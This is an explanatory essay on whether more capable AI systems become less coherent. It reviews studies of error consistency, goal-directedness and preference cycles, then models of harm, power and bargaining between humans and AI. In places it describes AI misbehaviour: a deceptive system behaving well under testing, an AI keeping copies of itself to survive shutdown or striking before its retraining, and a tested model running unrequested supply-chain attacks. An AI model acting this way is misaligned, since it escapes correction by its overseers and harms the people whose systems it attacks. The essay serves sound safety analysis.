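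Online commenters on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suspected that raters had confused coherence with simplicity, the same problem that makes a thermostat look more coherent than Google. One commenter gave the example of an oak tree, which seems coherent even though it won't pull a lever to get water when it needs it.

The same commenter thought the result for organisations might come from how they got onto the list. Suppose one die determines an organisation's intelligence and another its coherence, and an organisation becomes famous only if the dice add up to at least nine. Famous organisations with an intelligence of 3 must have a coherence of 6, while those with an intelligence of 6 have an average coherence of 4.5. A survey of famous organisations would find that the smarter ones were less coherent, even though the two traits are unrelated in organisations generally. The commenter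 didn't think this explained the result for plants and animals.

The survey is weak evidence about whether AI systems will waste more of their abilities as they improve, though it is decent evidence about how a few scientists use the words "intelligence" and "coherence". Sohl-Dickstein himself recommended replacing the raters' opinions with measurements.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

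He later joined Anthropic and helped to make such measurements in the study by Hägele and colleagues, who did the research in the summer of 2025. They gave AI models the same question many times and divided the resulting error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct answer. Variance is the average squared distance between the model's individual answers and its average answer. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error.

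For example, suppose three models each estimate the length of a 100-metre bridge many times. Each gives two answers equally often.

| Answers (metres) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 or 112 | 100 | 4 | 104 | 4% |
| 90 or 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 99 or 101 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The first two models have almost the same total error, but the first consistently overestimates the length (bias), while the second is right on average but erratic (variance). Hägele and colleagues asked which type of error would dominate in very capable systems. They associate bias with an AI that steadily pursues the wrong goal, and variance with unpredictable failures like those that cause industrial accidents.

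The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The tasks included GPQA, which consists of difficult science questions, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They also included multiple-choice questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected, and SWE-bench, in which models try to fix real software problems and automated tests check their code. Each model generally answered each question at least 30 times.

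When every SWE-bench task has the same number of tests, error-incoherence over the whole set is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would turn into a pass if the model tried again. If a test passes in a fraction p of runs, its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)², and its variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so for a single test it equals p.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

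Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. When Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by how long the models reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length for every model and task. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions. In an example they chose because its variance was among the highest, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about disconnection on almost every attempt.

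Models also reason longer about harder questions. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* thought this made the result obvious, because difficulty causes more mistakes but gives a model no new reason to pursue a wrong goal. But a hard question can also mislead a model in the same way every time, and on GPQA both bias and variance grew with reasoning length, though variance grew faster.

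To separate the effect of reasoning length from that of question difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split each model's attempts at the same question into those with more reasoning than its median for that question and those with less. Both groups had similar accuracy, but errors in the longer group were substantially less consistent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation that doesn't depend on any property of the models. A short argument may be able to make only one or two of the available answers look plausible, while a long one could support any of them.

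A different experiment also suggests that long reasoning isn't the cause. When Hägele and colleagues changed the models' settings to allow more reasoning, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be a sign that a model is struggling with a question, which could still help someone decide whether to trust the answer.

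Averaging several attempts reduced the inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If the model that estimates the bridge at 90 or 110 metres averaged four independent answers, its variance would fall from 100 to 25, but the model that answers 108 or 112 would still be off by about 10 metres. Averaging can't undo an action that an AI agent has already taken, such as deleting a database, so it works mainly when a system can compare its options before it acts.

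### Larger models

Making the models larger had less consistent effects. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models did better on MMLU at every level of difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, a trend Hägele and colleagues describe as noisy. They found a similar pattern on GPQA. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence also rose with size in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

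Error-incoherence can rise without a model becoming more erratic. Suppose a model fails one software test every time and another test half the time. Its total error is 1.5 and its variance is 0.25, so its error-incoherence is 17%. If a larger model always passes the first test and still fails the second half the time, its error-incoherence is 50%. The larger model makes a third as many errors and is just as consistent on each test.

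Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which they took to mean that models learn the right goal before they learn to pursue it reliably. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the smaller models missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal. This objection seems right. The experiment shows how one skill develops in very simple models, but it can't show whether a capable AI would acquire the wrong goal.

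The paper also argues that systems that act as optimisers are a tiny fraction of all possible systems, so developers should not expect to get one without considerable effort. The critic, quoting a response from Claude, replied that systems that produce grammatical English are also a tiny fraction. Training doesn't pick systems at random, and AI companies are working hard to build systems that pursue long tasks.

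### The critique of February 2026 and the reply

The critic's main objection was to the measure itself. A nearly faultless model, like the one that estimates the bridge at 99 or 101 metres, can have an error-incoherence of 100% and still be extremely effective at whatever it is trying to do. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question has an error-incoherence of zero. The critic thought the paper had switched from this technical measure to the ordinary meaning of "incoherent" when it drew conclusions about the danger of future AI.

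One commenter added that good decisions are sometimes deliberately random. In rock paper scissors, a player who always chooses rock is easy to beat, and the safest strategy is to choose each move at random with equal probability. A measure of consistency between attempts would count this as noise. That would be a serious problem in a negotiation or a cyberattack, where being unpredictable can be an advantage, but not for the paper's multiple-choice questions, which have one right answer.

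Another commenter defended the paper's reasoning, arguing that a very capable system with the wrong goal could usually identify the best way to pursue that goal, so it should fail in the same way each time. The commenter cited a game-playing AI that had learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, and did so consistently. On this view, a high share of inconsistent errors is some evidence against a capable system with a wrong goal. But the critic pointed out that a deceptive system could behave well during testing. Its only visible errors would then be unintentional mistakes, so it would look inconsistent but friendly.

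A member of the research team replied that some of the criticism was right, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. The researcher said the team had studied only "cross-sample error-consistency", which is whether a model makes the same errors when it repeats a task. They had not studied how few errors a model makes, or whether errors within a single attempt are related. *From drift to hot mess failures*, a later proposal for measuring unreliability in long tasks, adopted this narrower description.

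In the conference abstract, the team reported that models became more "incoherent" as they reasoned longer. In the revised paper, they use the term "error-incoherence" and say that the models' failures became more incoherent. In the revised blog post, they call the result on reasoning length their most robust finding and describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. These changes make the claims much easier to defend. But in the paper's abstract, they still conclude that future AI is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently, which the experiments support only weakly.

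*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that even the narrower measure groups together inconsistent errors that have at least three different causes and would need different remedies.

### Do models use the abilities they have?

A model might give consistent answers and still not put much of its ability into a task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured this with the formula

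goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and a score of 0 means it does no better than acting at random. The score is close to the coherent fraction in Sohl-Dickstein's product formula. It compares a model with its own abilities rather than an ideal chooser's, so a weak model can score 1 on a task it does badly.

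In one of the tests, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. Each block is 5 to 10 centimetres high, and each measurement has a typical error of 10% of the block's height. For an 8-centimetre block, that is 0.8 centimetres, but averaging 16 measurements reduces the error to 0.2 centimetres. A sensible model would therefore measure each block many times before choosing.

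To find out how well a model could do on the tower task, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to estimate the height of a single block. They recorded its errors and then simulated 10,000 attempts at the task, adding errors of the same size to the true heights and picking the two blocks that appeared tallest. With five blocks, a random pair has an average total height of 15 centimetres. If the simulated towers averaged 17 centimetres and the model's real towers averaged 16.5, the model would have gained 1.5 centimetres over random compared with the simulation's 2, so its goal-directedness would be 0.75.

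In other tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Sometimes the environment also replaced one action in five with a random one and inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, even though no task had more than five blocks. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two of the newer models, came closest to a score of 1. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only a little.

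It's hard to say how much of the gap was due to a lack of effort. Combining several skills is arguably a skill of its own, and a model could be good at each part of a job but unable to keep track of all the parts together. Everitt and colleagues would count that as a failure to use its abilities, but others might call it a missing ability. The researchers also had to leave out reasoning models, which often invented responses from the simulated environment, so the results provide little evidence about the type of model that developers now rely on for long tasks.

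*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses part of this difficulty by testing an agent's abilities before changing its surroundings. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult and with tasks that required intermediate goals, but harder tasks and irrelevant features that resembled goals affected its performance. It seems to be distractible but still to pursue its goal across a range of situations. The study also examined the agent's internal activity for information about its goal, which may eventually help to distinguish an agent that has lost track of its goal from one that can't reach it.

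### Consistent preferences

A third approach is to test whether a model's choices are consistent with each other. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two states they preferred, and presented each pair in both orders so that a habit of picking the first option would not look like a preference.

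If a model prefers a parrot to a bicycle and a bicycle to a holiday, it should prefer a parrot to a holiday. Choosing the holiday over the parrot would create a cycle, which doesn't fit any single ranking. Three comparisons can come out in eight ways, and two of those are cycles, so a model choosing at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles became much rarer as models got larger, and that the largest models produced them less than 1% of the time. Larger models also expressed their preferences more decisively.

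Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. They gave every outcome an average utility and a variance, because a model may not choose the same way each time, and calculated the probability of preferring x to y as

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ² is its variance, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the average utility is 1 for x and 0 for y, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The function fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

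This is the clearest evidence against the claim that smarter systems are always less coherent, because Sohl-Dickstein asked his raters to consider, among other things, whether a system's preferences fit a single utility function. But the models only stated which descriptions they preferred. A person can consistently rank exercise above work and work above television, and still spend every evening watching television. A program that always picked whichever description came first in the alphabet would also never produce a cycle, even though it would not be trying to achieve anything.

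### Reliability over long tasks

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, so a model's failures to keep working towards a goal already lower it. METR also reports a shorter horizon, at 80% success. The gap between the two horizons does not by itself show whether a model becomes less coherent the longer it works.

Suppose a model has a constant risk λ of making a task-ending mistake in each hour of work. Its chance of completing a t-hour task is then e^(−λt). This falls to 80% when t is 0.223/λ and to 50% when t is 0.693/λ, so the 50% horizon is about 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours and a 99% horizon of just under nine minutes.

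If the model lost track of its work as it went on, its risk of failure would increase during the task. If that risk grew in proportion to the time already spent, the success rate would fall slowly at first and quickly later, and the ratio between the horizons would be only about 1.8. A model that becomes less coherent over time would therefore have horizons that are closer together than those of a model with a constant risk.

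Differences in difficulty have the opposite effect. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a risk of 0.1 per hour, and half are hard, with a risk of 1 per hour. The model would have a 50% horizon of about 1.8 hours and an 80% horizon of about 0.44 hours, a ratio of 4.1. The risk never changes within a task, but the hard tasks cause most of the early failures. Any mixture of constant risks gives a ratio of at least 3.1. A ratio above 3.1 therefore doesn't show that a model is losing coherence, and a ratio of 3.1 could come from a model that does lose coherence on tasks that vary in difficulty. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to run the model repeatedly on the same tasks and record when it goes wrong.

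We can learn more from the horizons about how much reliability matters. In the earlier example of a 50-day plan that any lapse would ruin, raising daily reliability from 90% to 99% made success far more likely. Hägele and colleagues cite research which found that language models also do much better on long tasks when each step becomes slightly more reliable. A model can therefore become much better at carrying out plans even if its remaining errors are no more consistent than before.

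### What changes with capability

Larger models have more consistent preferences, and models that make fewer mistakes per step can carry out longer plans. An AI system would need both kinds of coherence to pursue a goal over time. There is too little evidence to tell whether more capable models put a larger share of their abilities into a task. The share of errors that are inconsistent rises as models reason for longer, but it doesn't reliably rise or fall with model size. Only the survey, which measured opinions, found that coherence generally falls as intelligence rises.

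These results are hard to extend to much more capable systems, partly because a question's difficulty depends on the model answering it. Questions that were hard for Qwen3 may be easy for a later model, and its few remaining errors on them might be more consistent. But people will also give better models harder work. Error-incoherence could therefore fall on every fixed set of questions while staying high in everyday use, and neither trend would measure how often the system fails.

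Hägele and colleagues could measure bias only because their tasks had known right answers. Their experiments do not cover a system that understands the test and pursues a different goal elsewhere, or one with a goal that nobody thought to check for. The researchers also avoided tasks where the training objective was badly chosen. They worry that in such cases the flaw in the objective would eventually account for most of the error, because greater capability would reduce the model's other errors but not that one. By their reasoning, a highly capable system could consistently pursue the wrong goal if its developers trained it to.

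## How a difference in power becomes harm, in either direction

A system does not have to pursue a wrong goal consistently to do harm, and Branwen built his reply to Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 post on this point. He reconstructed the post's argument in four steps:

1. An agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also the more coherent planner of the two.
2. More powerful agents are less coherent.
3. More powerful agents therefore can't harm weaker ones.
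4. Humans are weaker than a superintelligent AI would be, so it couldn't harm them.

The conclusion follows if the first two steps are true. Branwen set the second aside and disputed the first, arguing that greater coherence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causing harm. To show that it isn't sufficient, he noted that he had accidentally broken thermostats that controlled temperature with perfect coherence. To show that it isn't necessary, he pointed to the US Congress, which ranked near the bottom for coherence but passes laws that bind and often harm his readers.

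Branwen also rewrote the post as if an amoeba had written it about humans. The amoeba considers the worry that a human working for a food factory will exterminate amoebae with bleach and soap and cover the Earth in crops. It surveys microbes, humans and human organisations, finds that the smarter ones are less coherent, and decides that the worry is overblown. But humans do kill amoebae in enormous numbers, so the amoeba must have made a mistake, and he asked why the same reasoning would work any better when humans apply it to AI.

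### Is the reconstruction fair?

Only the second step is Sohl-Dickstein's, since he expected incoherent AI to cause accidents. In a footnote, he listed other AI disasters he considered at least as plausible as a misaligned superintelligence. They included a world war in which every side uses AI to aim weapons of mass destruction at civilians, and a state that orders an obedient superintelligence to make everyone compliant forever.

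A fairer version of his argument would apply only to takeovers, which he thought required supercoherence. Branwen's broken thermostats don't refute this version, because they are examples of accidents, not takeovers.

The amoebae example still counts against this argument. People are by definition not supercoherent, yet they have drained lakes and turned much of the planet's land into farms with no regard for what lived there. If the gap in power is large enough, human levels of coherence seem to be enough for taking over.

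Sohl-Dickstein thought incoherence had the advantage of being obvious at every stage of development, whereas a supercoherent AI with a slightly wrong goal might seem cooperative until that goal conflicted with human interests. He is probably right about frequent failures, but testing can miss rare ones. If a system does something destructive on one task in 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks would miss the problem about 90% of the time. If the system then handled a million tasks a day, it would do something destructive about 100 times a day.

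### Amoebae that kill people

The comparison with amoebae also shows harm in the other direction, because some amoebae kill people. *Entamoeba histolytica* lives in the human gut and can cause amoebic dysentery. *Neutrophils versus Protozoan Parasites*, a review article, reports more than 26,000 deaths a year, based on a 2016 study of the global burden of disease. *Amoebiasis*, another review, mentions reports of more than 55,000. Both figures are uncertain, partly because the disease is most common where sanitation and medical care are poor.

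*Naegleria fowleri*, the "brain-eating amoeba", lives in warm fresh water and enters the brain through the nose. *Host factors, inflammatory markers, and clinical outcomes of Naegleria fowleri meningoencephalitis* reports that doctors have recorded fewer than 500 cases worldwide since 1965 and that more than 97% of patients have died. In the United States, four of the 167 people with confirmed infections between 1962 and 2024 survived, as International Business Times reported in *After Louisiana Girl's Death From Brain-Eating Amoeba* (2026). The amoeba kills people without hunting them. Katrina Velle, a cell biologist quoted in the article, explained that it looks for "nooks and crannies where their bacteria should be".

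By any of the measures in the earlier sections, a swimmer has far more power over the environment than an amoeba. An amoeba in a lake can still kill her if it gets into her nose, but it can't harm her if she stays out of the water. People can also defend themselves. *Epidemiology of and Risk Factors for Amebic Meningoencephalitis, Kerala, India, 2025* reports 159 cases of brain infection by several kinds of amoeba in the Indian state between January and early November 2025, and links the disease to bathing in natural water and to household water without chlorine.

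Kerala's doctors now test for amoebae as soon as they see a brain infection, instead of waiting until other tests come back negative. The state's health minister said this and other measures had cut the death rate to about 24%, according to NDTV's *17 Deaths In 4 Months Linked To 'Brain-Eating Amoeba' In Kerala* (2026). That figure covers other species too, and wider testing may find milder cases, so it isn't comparable with the 97% for *Naegleria*. But early treatment has probably saved lives.

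Although amoebae don't threaten humanity as a whole, they show that a weak agent can kill a powerful one in the right circumstances. Ranking agents by their power over the environment is therefore not enough to determine which can harm which.

### Capacity to harm

*Capacity to harm* is the largest loss one party can impose on another, given the other's best defence. It has a separate value for each direction. For harm by A to B, it is

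Harm(A→B) = min over d of max over a of L(a, d)

L(a, d) is B's loss if A takes action a while B has defence d. For each defence, we find the action that would cause B the greatest loss. B then picks the defence for which that loss is smallest.

How much A can harm B depends on A's reach (the things A can affect), B's exposure (how much B would lose if A affected them), and how much of that loss B can prevent or repair. *Naegleria* has almost no reach, because it can hurt people only through the nose. But a person whose brain it infects is completely exposed and has little defence left.

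The formula assumes that B must choose a defence before A acts. Suppose a shop has two doors and the owner has one padlock. She loses her stock if she has to lock one door in the evening and the burglar can check which, but she loses nothing if she sees him coming and has time to move the padlock to the right door. An agent that is faster than the other side can therefore do more harm, even if its speed gives it no new actions. This matters for AI because software can act much faster than people can notice and respond.

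Capacity to harm, like empowerment, measures what an agent could do, so an agent's incoherence does not reduce it. Incoherence may still affect how likely the agent is to find the worst attack or carry it out.

### Sixteen outcomes and an off switch

Suppose A can choose among 16 outcomes, which gives it four bits of empowerment, and B can choose between two, which gives it one. B's choice is whether to press A's off switch. If none of A's outcomes affects B, A can't harm B, but B can take away everything A has. Small changes to the example can produce very different results, even if A still starts with four bits and B with one.

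| Situation | What A can do to B | What B can do to A |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | Nothing | Shut it down |
| One of A's outcomes jams the switch, and A acts first | Nothing | Nothing |
| A has a copy running elsewhere | Nothing | Stop one copy |
| A runs the only heating in B's house in winter | Leave B in the cold | Shut it down, but lose the heating |

In the last row, B can harm A as much as in the first, but B would also suffer from doing so. People who come to depend on an AI system may be in B's position. They could still switch it off, but they would be less and less willing to.

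Turner worries about the second and third rows. In his dissertation, he considers the suggestion that people could simply turn off an AI that did something bad. He replies that an AI smarter than any human could also think of this and would prepare for it. It might, for example, always keep a copy of itself somewhere, and he notes that computer worms rarely disappear completely. This is a good reason not to rely on an off switch that the AI can reach. But an AI that expects to be shut down may still be unable to prevent it, just as a prisoner who knows exactly when guards will search his cell may have nowhere to hide anything.

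### Intent, by-products and accidents

How coherence affects harm depends on whether the harm is deliberate, a side effect or an accident. A cleaner who disinfects a kitchen kills amoebae on purpose. A developer who drains a pond to build a car park kills them as a side effect. Someone who knocks over a bottle of bleach kills them by accident and gains nothing from it.

Deliberate harm against an opponent who fights back usually requires the most coherence, since the attacker may have to carry out a long plan. Harm as a by-product also increases with coherence, because a developer who finishes his projects drains more ponds than one who keeps changing his mind. The developer can kill the amoebae in a pond without outwitting them or even knowing they exist. Similarly, an AI system that did an enormous amount of useful work could harm people without being hostile to them, for instance by using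 up water or electricity they needed.

Accidents differ from deliberate harm because incoherence can make them more common. They are also easier to defend against in one sense. After someone tapes down a cable, a saboteur will look for another one, but a person who tripped over it by accident won't.

### From 1 to 70

The product formula from the earlier section on incoherence gives a rough idea of how much activity could lead to accidents. If an agent has capability C and applies a fraction f of it coherently, the remaining C(1 − f) is undirected.

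| | Earlier system | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 10 | 100 |
| Coherent fraction | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Directed activity | 9 | 30 |
| Undirected activity | 1 | 70 |

Undirected activity grows 70-fold, while directed activity roughly triples. If each unit of undirected activity caused as much damage as before, accidental harm would also grow 70-fold. To keep total accidental harm constant, people would have to cut the damage per unit to a seventieth of what it was.

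They might manage this. Much of the 70 could be wasted thinking, such as going back and forth between two answers without acting on either. People can also check a system's work, keep backups and limit which actions it may take. But a more capable system is likely to get access to more important things, which would make each mistake more damaging. Hägele and colleagues begin their paper by observing that failures become more serious as people give AI broader tasks.

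The increase from 1 to 70 also isn't evidence of takeover, because undirected activity doesn't amount to a coordinated attempt to take control, however much of it there is. But directed activity has grown too, even though the coherent share has fallen. If the later system's goal is wrong, it does more than three times as much to pursue that goal as the earlier system did.

Branwen made a related point using insurance as an analogy. Suppose claims on each policy average $1,000 a year, with a standard deviation of $2,000, and policies are independent. With 100 policies, total claims average $100,000 with a standard deviation of $20,000, or 20%. With 10,000 policies, they average $10 million with a standard deviation of $200,000, or 2%. The larger total is much more predictable in percentage terms, but in a bad year it exceeds the average by ten times as many dollars. An insurer can hold larger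 reserves to cover this, but humanity can't, because it has only one planet.

### POWER with several agents

So far, we have looked at capacity to harm in small examples. A version of POWER with several agents offers a more general way to ask whether one agent's gain is another's loss. Jacob Stavrianos (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project that Turner supervised, defines it as

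POWERᵢ = average over agent i's goals of [max over aᵢ of i's expected reward, given the others' strategies]

The definition of POWER is the same as for a single agent, except that it also takes the other agents' behaviour into account. Someone working on a team project has the most POWER if her colleagues do whatever she asks, and the least if they sabotage everything she tries.

In a *constant-sum game*, the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so one player can gain only if another loses. Stavrianos proved that the sum of the players' POWER in such a game is never less than this total, and equals it only at a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone. Each player's POWER is at least the reward that player actually gets, because playing optimally can't be worse than playing as usual. The actual rewards add up to the fixed total, so the sum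 of the players' POWER is larger than the total if any player could be playing better.

In rock paper scissors, for example, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, so the two players' scores always add up to zero.

| A's strategy | B's strategy | A's POWER | B's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | Always rock | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always rock | Random | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Random | Random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

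In the first row, each player could win every time by switching to paper. When B starts to play at random, A can no longer do this, but B's POWER stays the same. Getting better at the game lowers the opponent's POWER without raising the player's own. Stavrianos concluded that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter, because they stop making mistakes that others can exploit. If AI systems improved while people played only as well as they always had, people would lose POWER.

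One commenter found this obvious, since better play always leaves an opponent less room. Turner replied that he had at first expected the sum to be constant in every constant-sum game, and that the theorem had surprised him. He also pointed out that the definition of POWER leaves out the advantage of committing first. In a game of chicken, for example, a driver who visibly tears off his steering wheel forces the other to swerve.

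The bigger problem in applying the theorem to AI is that relations between humans and AI are not constant-sum. A war could leave both sides worse off, and a new medicine could leave both better off. Stavrianos suspected that players with identical goals would all have maximal POWER at once, and that most real cases fall between that extreme and the constant-sum one. Turner has since added a warning to the copy of Stavrianos's article on his website, saying that it is a misconception to treat reward functions as an AI's goals. The theorem is still true, but we cannot infer from it what goals a trained system would have.

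### Two agents in a maze

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied a case between those two extremes, in which the agents' goals are unrelated. One agent, H, stands for a human, and the other, A, stands for a powerful AI. Both move around a small maze of 31 cells. The experiment has three stages:

1. H gets a random goal and learns the best policy for it in a world where A is not yet trying to achieve anything.
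2. H's policy is now frozen. A gets its own random goal and learns the best policy for it, given how H behaves.
3. After many repetitions with different goals, the researchers calculate each agent's POWER for every combination of positions.

The idea is that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that they would seem to be standing still. Harris and Suo then checked whether positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. They measured the correlation between the two agents' POWER, which would be 1 if the two always rose and fell together, and −1 if one always fell as the other rose.

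| Planning horizon | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four numbers are negative, although the agents' goals were unrelated. H generally had less POWER when A stood at a junction, where A had more options. In one pair of positions, H's POWER was 0.680 with A in a corridor and 0.653 with A at a junction.

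Preventing the agents from sharing a cell reduced conflict between short-sighted agents but increased it between far-sighted ones. Short-sighted agents both lost POWER when they stood next to each other and got in each other's way, so they had a common interest in keeping apart. With far-sighted agents, A could now trap H in a dead-end corridor, and A had its highest POWER in exactly the positions where it could do this. The advantage of trapping H appeared quite suddenly as the discount factor rose above about 0.9.

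An earlier experiment on a grid of nine cells also tested related goals. With identical goals, the correlation was 1, and H had slightly more POWER with A in the centre and itself in a corner (0.921) than the other way round (0.914), so H was better off when the more capable agent had the better position. With independent goals, the correlation was about −0.5. When the agents had identical goals some of the time and independent goals otherwise, the correlation reached zero at about 20% identical goals, though this threshold depends heavily on how the goals are mixed.

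These results illustrate how conflict can arise without hostility, but the design makes conflict more likely. Each agent received a separate random reward for every combination of the two positions, so its reward depended on where the other agent was. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own position, and the two had been able to share cells, neither would have affected the other. A's incentive to trap H presumably comes from the same feature, since controlling H's position gives A more control over its own reward.

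The comparison is also biased in A's favour, unless we expect AI systems to learn so quickly that people have no time to adapt. A's POWER assumes that A responds to H as well as possible, while H's POWER reflects habits H learned before A began to act. Real people would notice a few disappearances and stay out of dead ends.

### When it pays to spare the weaker side

Being able to destroy another group doesn't make destroying it worthwhile. People could wipe out many populations of bees, but they need bees to pollinate crops. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking their young, which would be easy prey. The wolves seem to catch rodents more easily near the monkeys, and the monkeys may get some protection from other predators. People and jellyfish mostly stay out of each other's way because avoiding jellyfish takes less effort than exterminating them.

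Some people expect AI systems to treat humans in a similar way. Greater capability would make it easier to destroy people, but also easier to avoid them or work with them. An AI system could also communicate with people, and the lack of communication is why people don't trade with ants, even though ants could do useful jobs in small spaces. On this view, capability alone gives no reason to expect relations between humans and AI to end worse than most relations between species.

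Let R be the value of everything the stronger side could take from the weaker side, c the cost of taking it, and v the value of what the weaker side provides if left alone. Sparing the weaker side pays if

v > R − c

Suppose a beehive takes up land worth $100 to a farmer, removing the hive would cost $50, and the bees' pollination is worth $500 a year to him. He should keep the bees. But if he can rent a machine that pollinates the crop for $30, the bees are worth only $30 to him, and he gains more by removing the hive. The weaker side's help is never worth more than the cheapest replacement costs. An AI system that needed people to run power stations and repair machines would have a strong reason to keep them alive, but much less reason once robots could do these jobs.

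The way humans have treated other species also offers limited reassurance, because most of the species they have left alone, such as those in the deep ocean, had little that humans wanted. Rainforest animals lived on land that humans wanted, and many have suffered badly from human indifference. Being useful to humans doesn't guarantee a good life either, as the treatment of hens in battery farms shows.

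### Bargaining instead of fighting

Political scientists use bargaining models to explain why countries usually settle their disputes without war. Suppose two sides want the same prize, worth 1 in total. The stronger side would win a war with probability p, but fighting would lose it c₁ and lose the weaker side c₂. The stronger side can expect p − c₁ from a war, and the weaker side 1 − p − c₂. Both would prefer to war any peaceful deal that gives the stronger side a share between p − c₁ and p + c₂. Such a deal always exists because both sides lose something by fighting.

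If the stronger side's chance of winning, p, is 0.7 and each side would lose 0.1 of what is at stake by fighting, the stronger side should accept any settlement that gives it more than 0.6, so the weaker side could keep up to 0.4. This supports the idea that an AI system with selfish goals might still prefer to earn money and obey the law. Trying to take over would be risky, and a system much better than people at making money could get most of what it wanted without violence.

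However, the model implies only that a deal is possible, and the deal may be terrible for people. If the AI would win with probability 0.999 and would lose 0.001 of the total by fighting, it has no reason to accept less than 0.998, which leaves people with 0.2% at most. That share might still support a comfortable life if the total were large enough, but people would have no way to demand more. This fits Tarsney's conclusion about agents close to total control, since such an agent gives up very little by fighting.

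Bargaining can also fail if the balance of power is about to change. Suppose people and an AI system are equally strong today, so p is 0.5, but next year the AI would win with probability 0.9. Fighting would set each side back by 0.1, and most of the prize lies in the future. People can expect 0.4 if they try to shut the AI down now. If they wait, the AI will accept nothing below 0.8, leaving them at most 0.2. They would be willing to wait if the AI could guarantee them 0.4, but they have no obvious way to hold it to that promise once it is stronger, so they have a reason to act first. An AI system that expected its developers to retrain or replace it next year would be in the same position, and might take a risk now that it would otherwise avoid.

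Laws are one possible way to make such promises believable. AI systems that wanted to keep their own property would have a reason to support property rights in general, including those of people. Older AI systems might be especially keen to do so because newer ones would eventually overtake them. People over 80 have little power to defend their savings by force, but younger people don't take those savings, partly because they expect to be old one day. This argument is weaker if AI systems can agree on rules that protect each other but not humans, because no AI system would ever become human and lose that protection.

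## What AI systems and humans could do to each other

AI systems in late 2026 can do serious damage, but they run on machines that people own, power and can switch off. A *superintelligence*, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost every task, might not depend on people in this way. Nobody has built one, so claims about what it could do are based on argument, while the evidence about current systems includes test results and a real attack.

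### What tests of current systems have found

The clearest evidence of danger is in computer security. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release with its cyber safeguards switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of simulated runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3% of runs. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one such attack in ten runs is 97% with Astra and 48% with Sol.

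This realised measure depends on both what a model can do and what it tends to do. The increase from 6.3% to 29.2% could therefore mean that Astra is better at such attacks, more inclined to make them, or both. A simulated network is also only a rough guide to real networks, whose owners may notice an attack and respond.

The evidence on biology is thinner. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026), Anthropic said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced people who wanted to cause harm, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The only randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show how much current models help.

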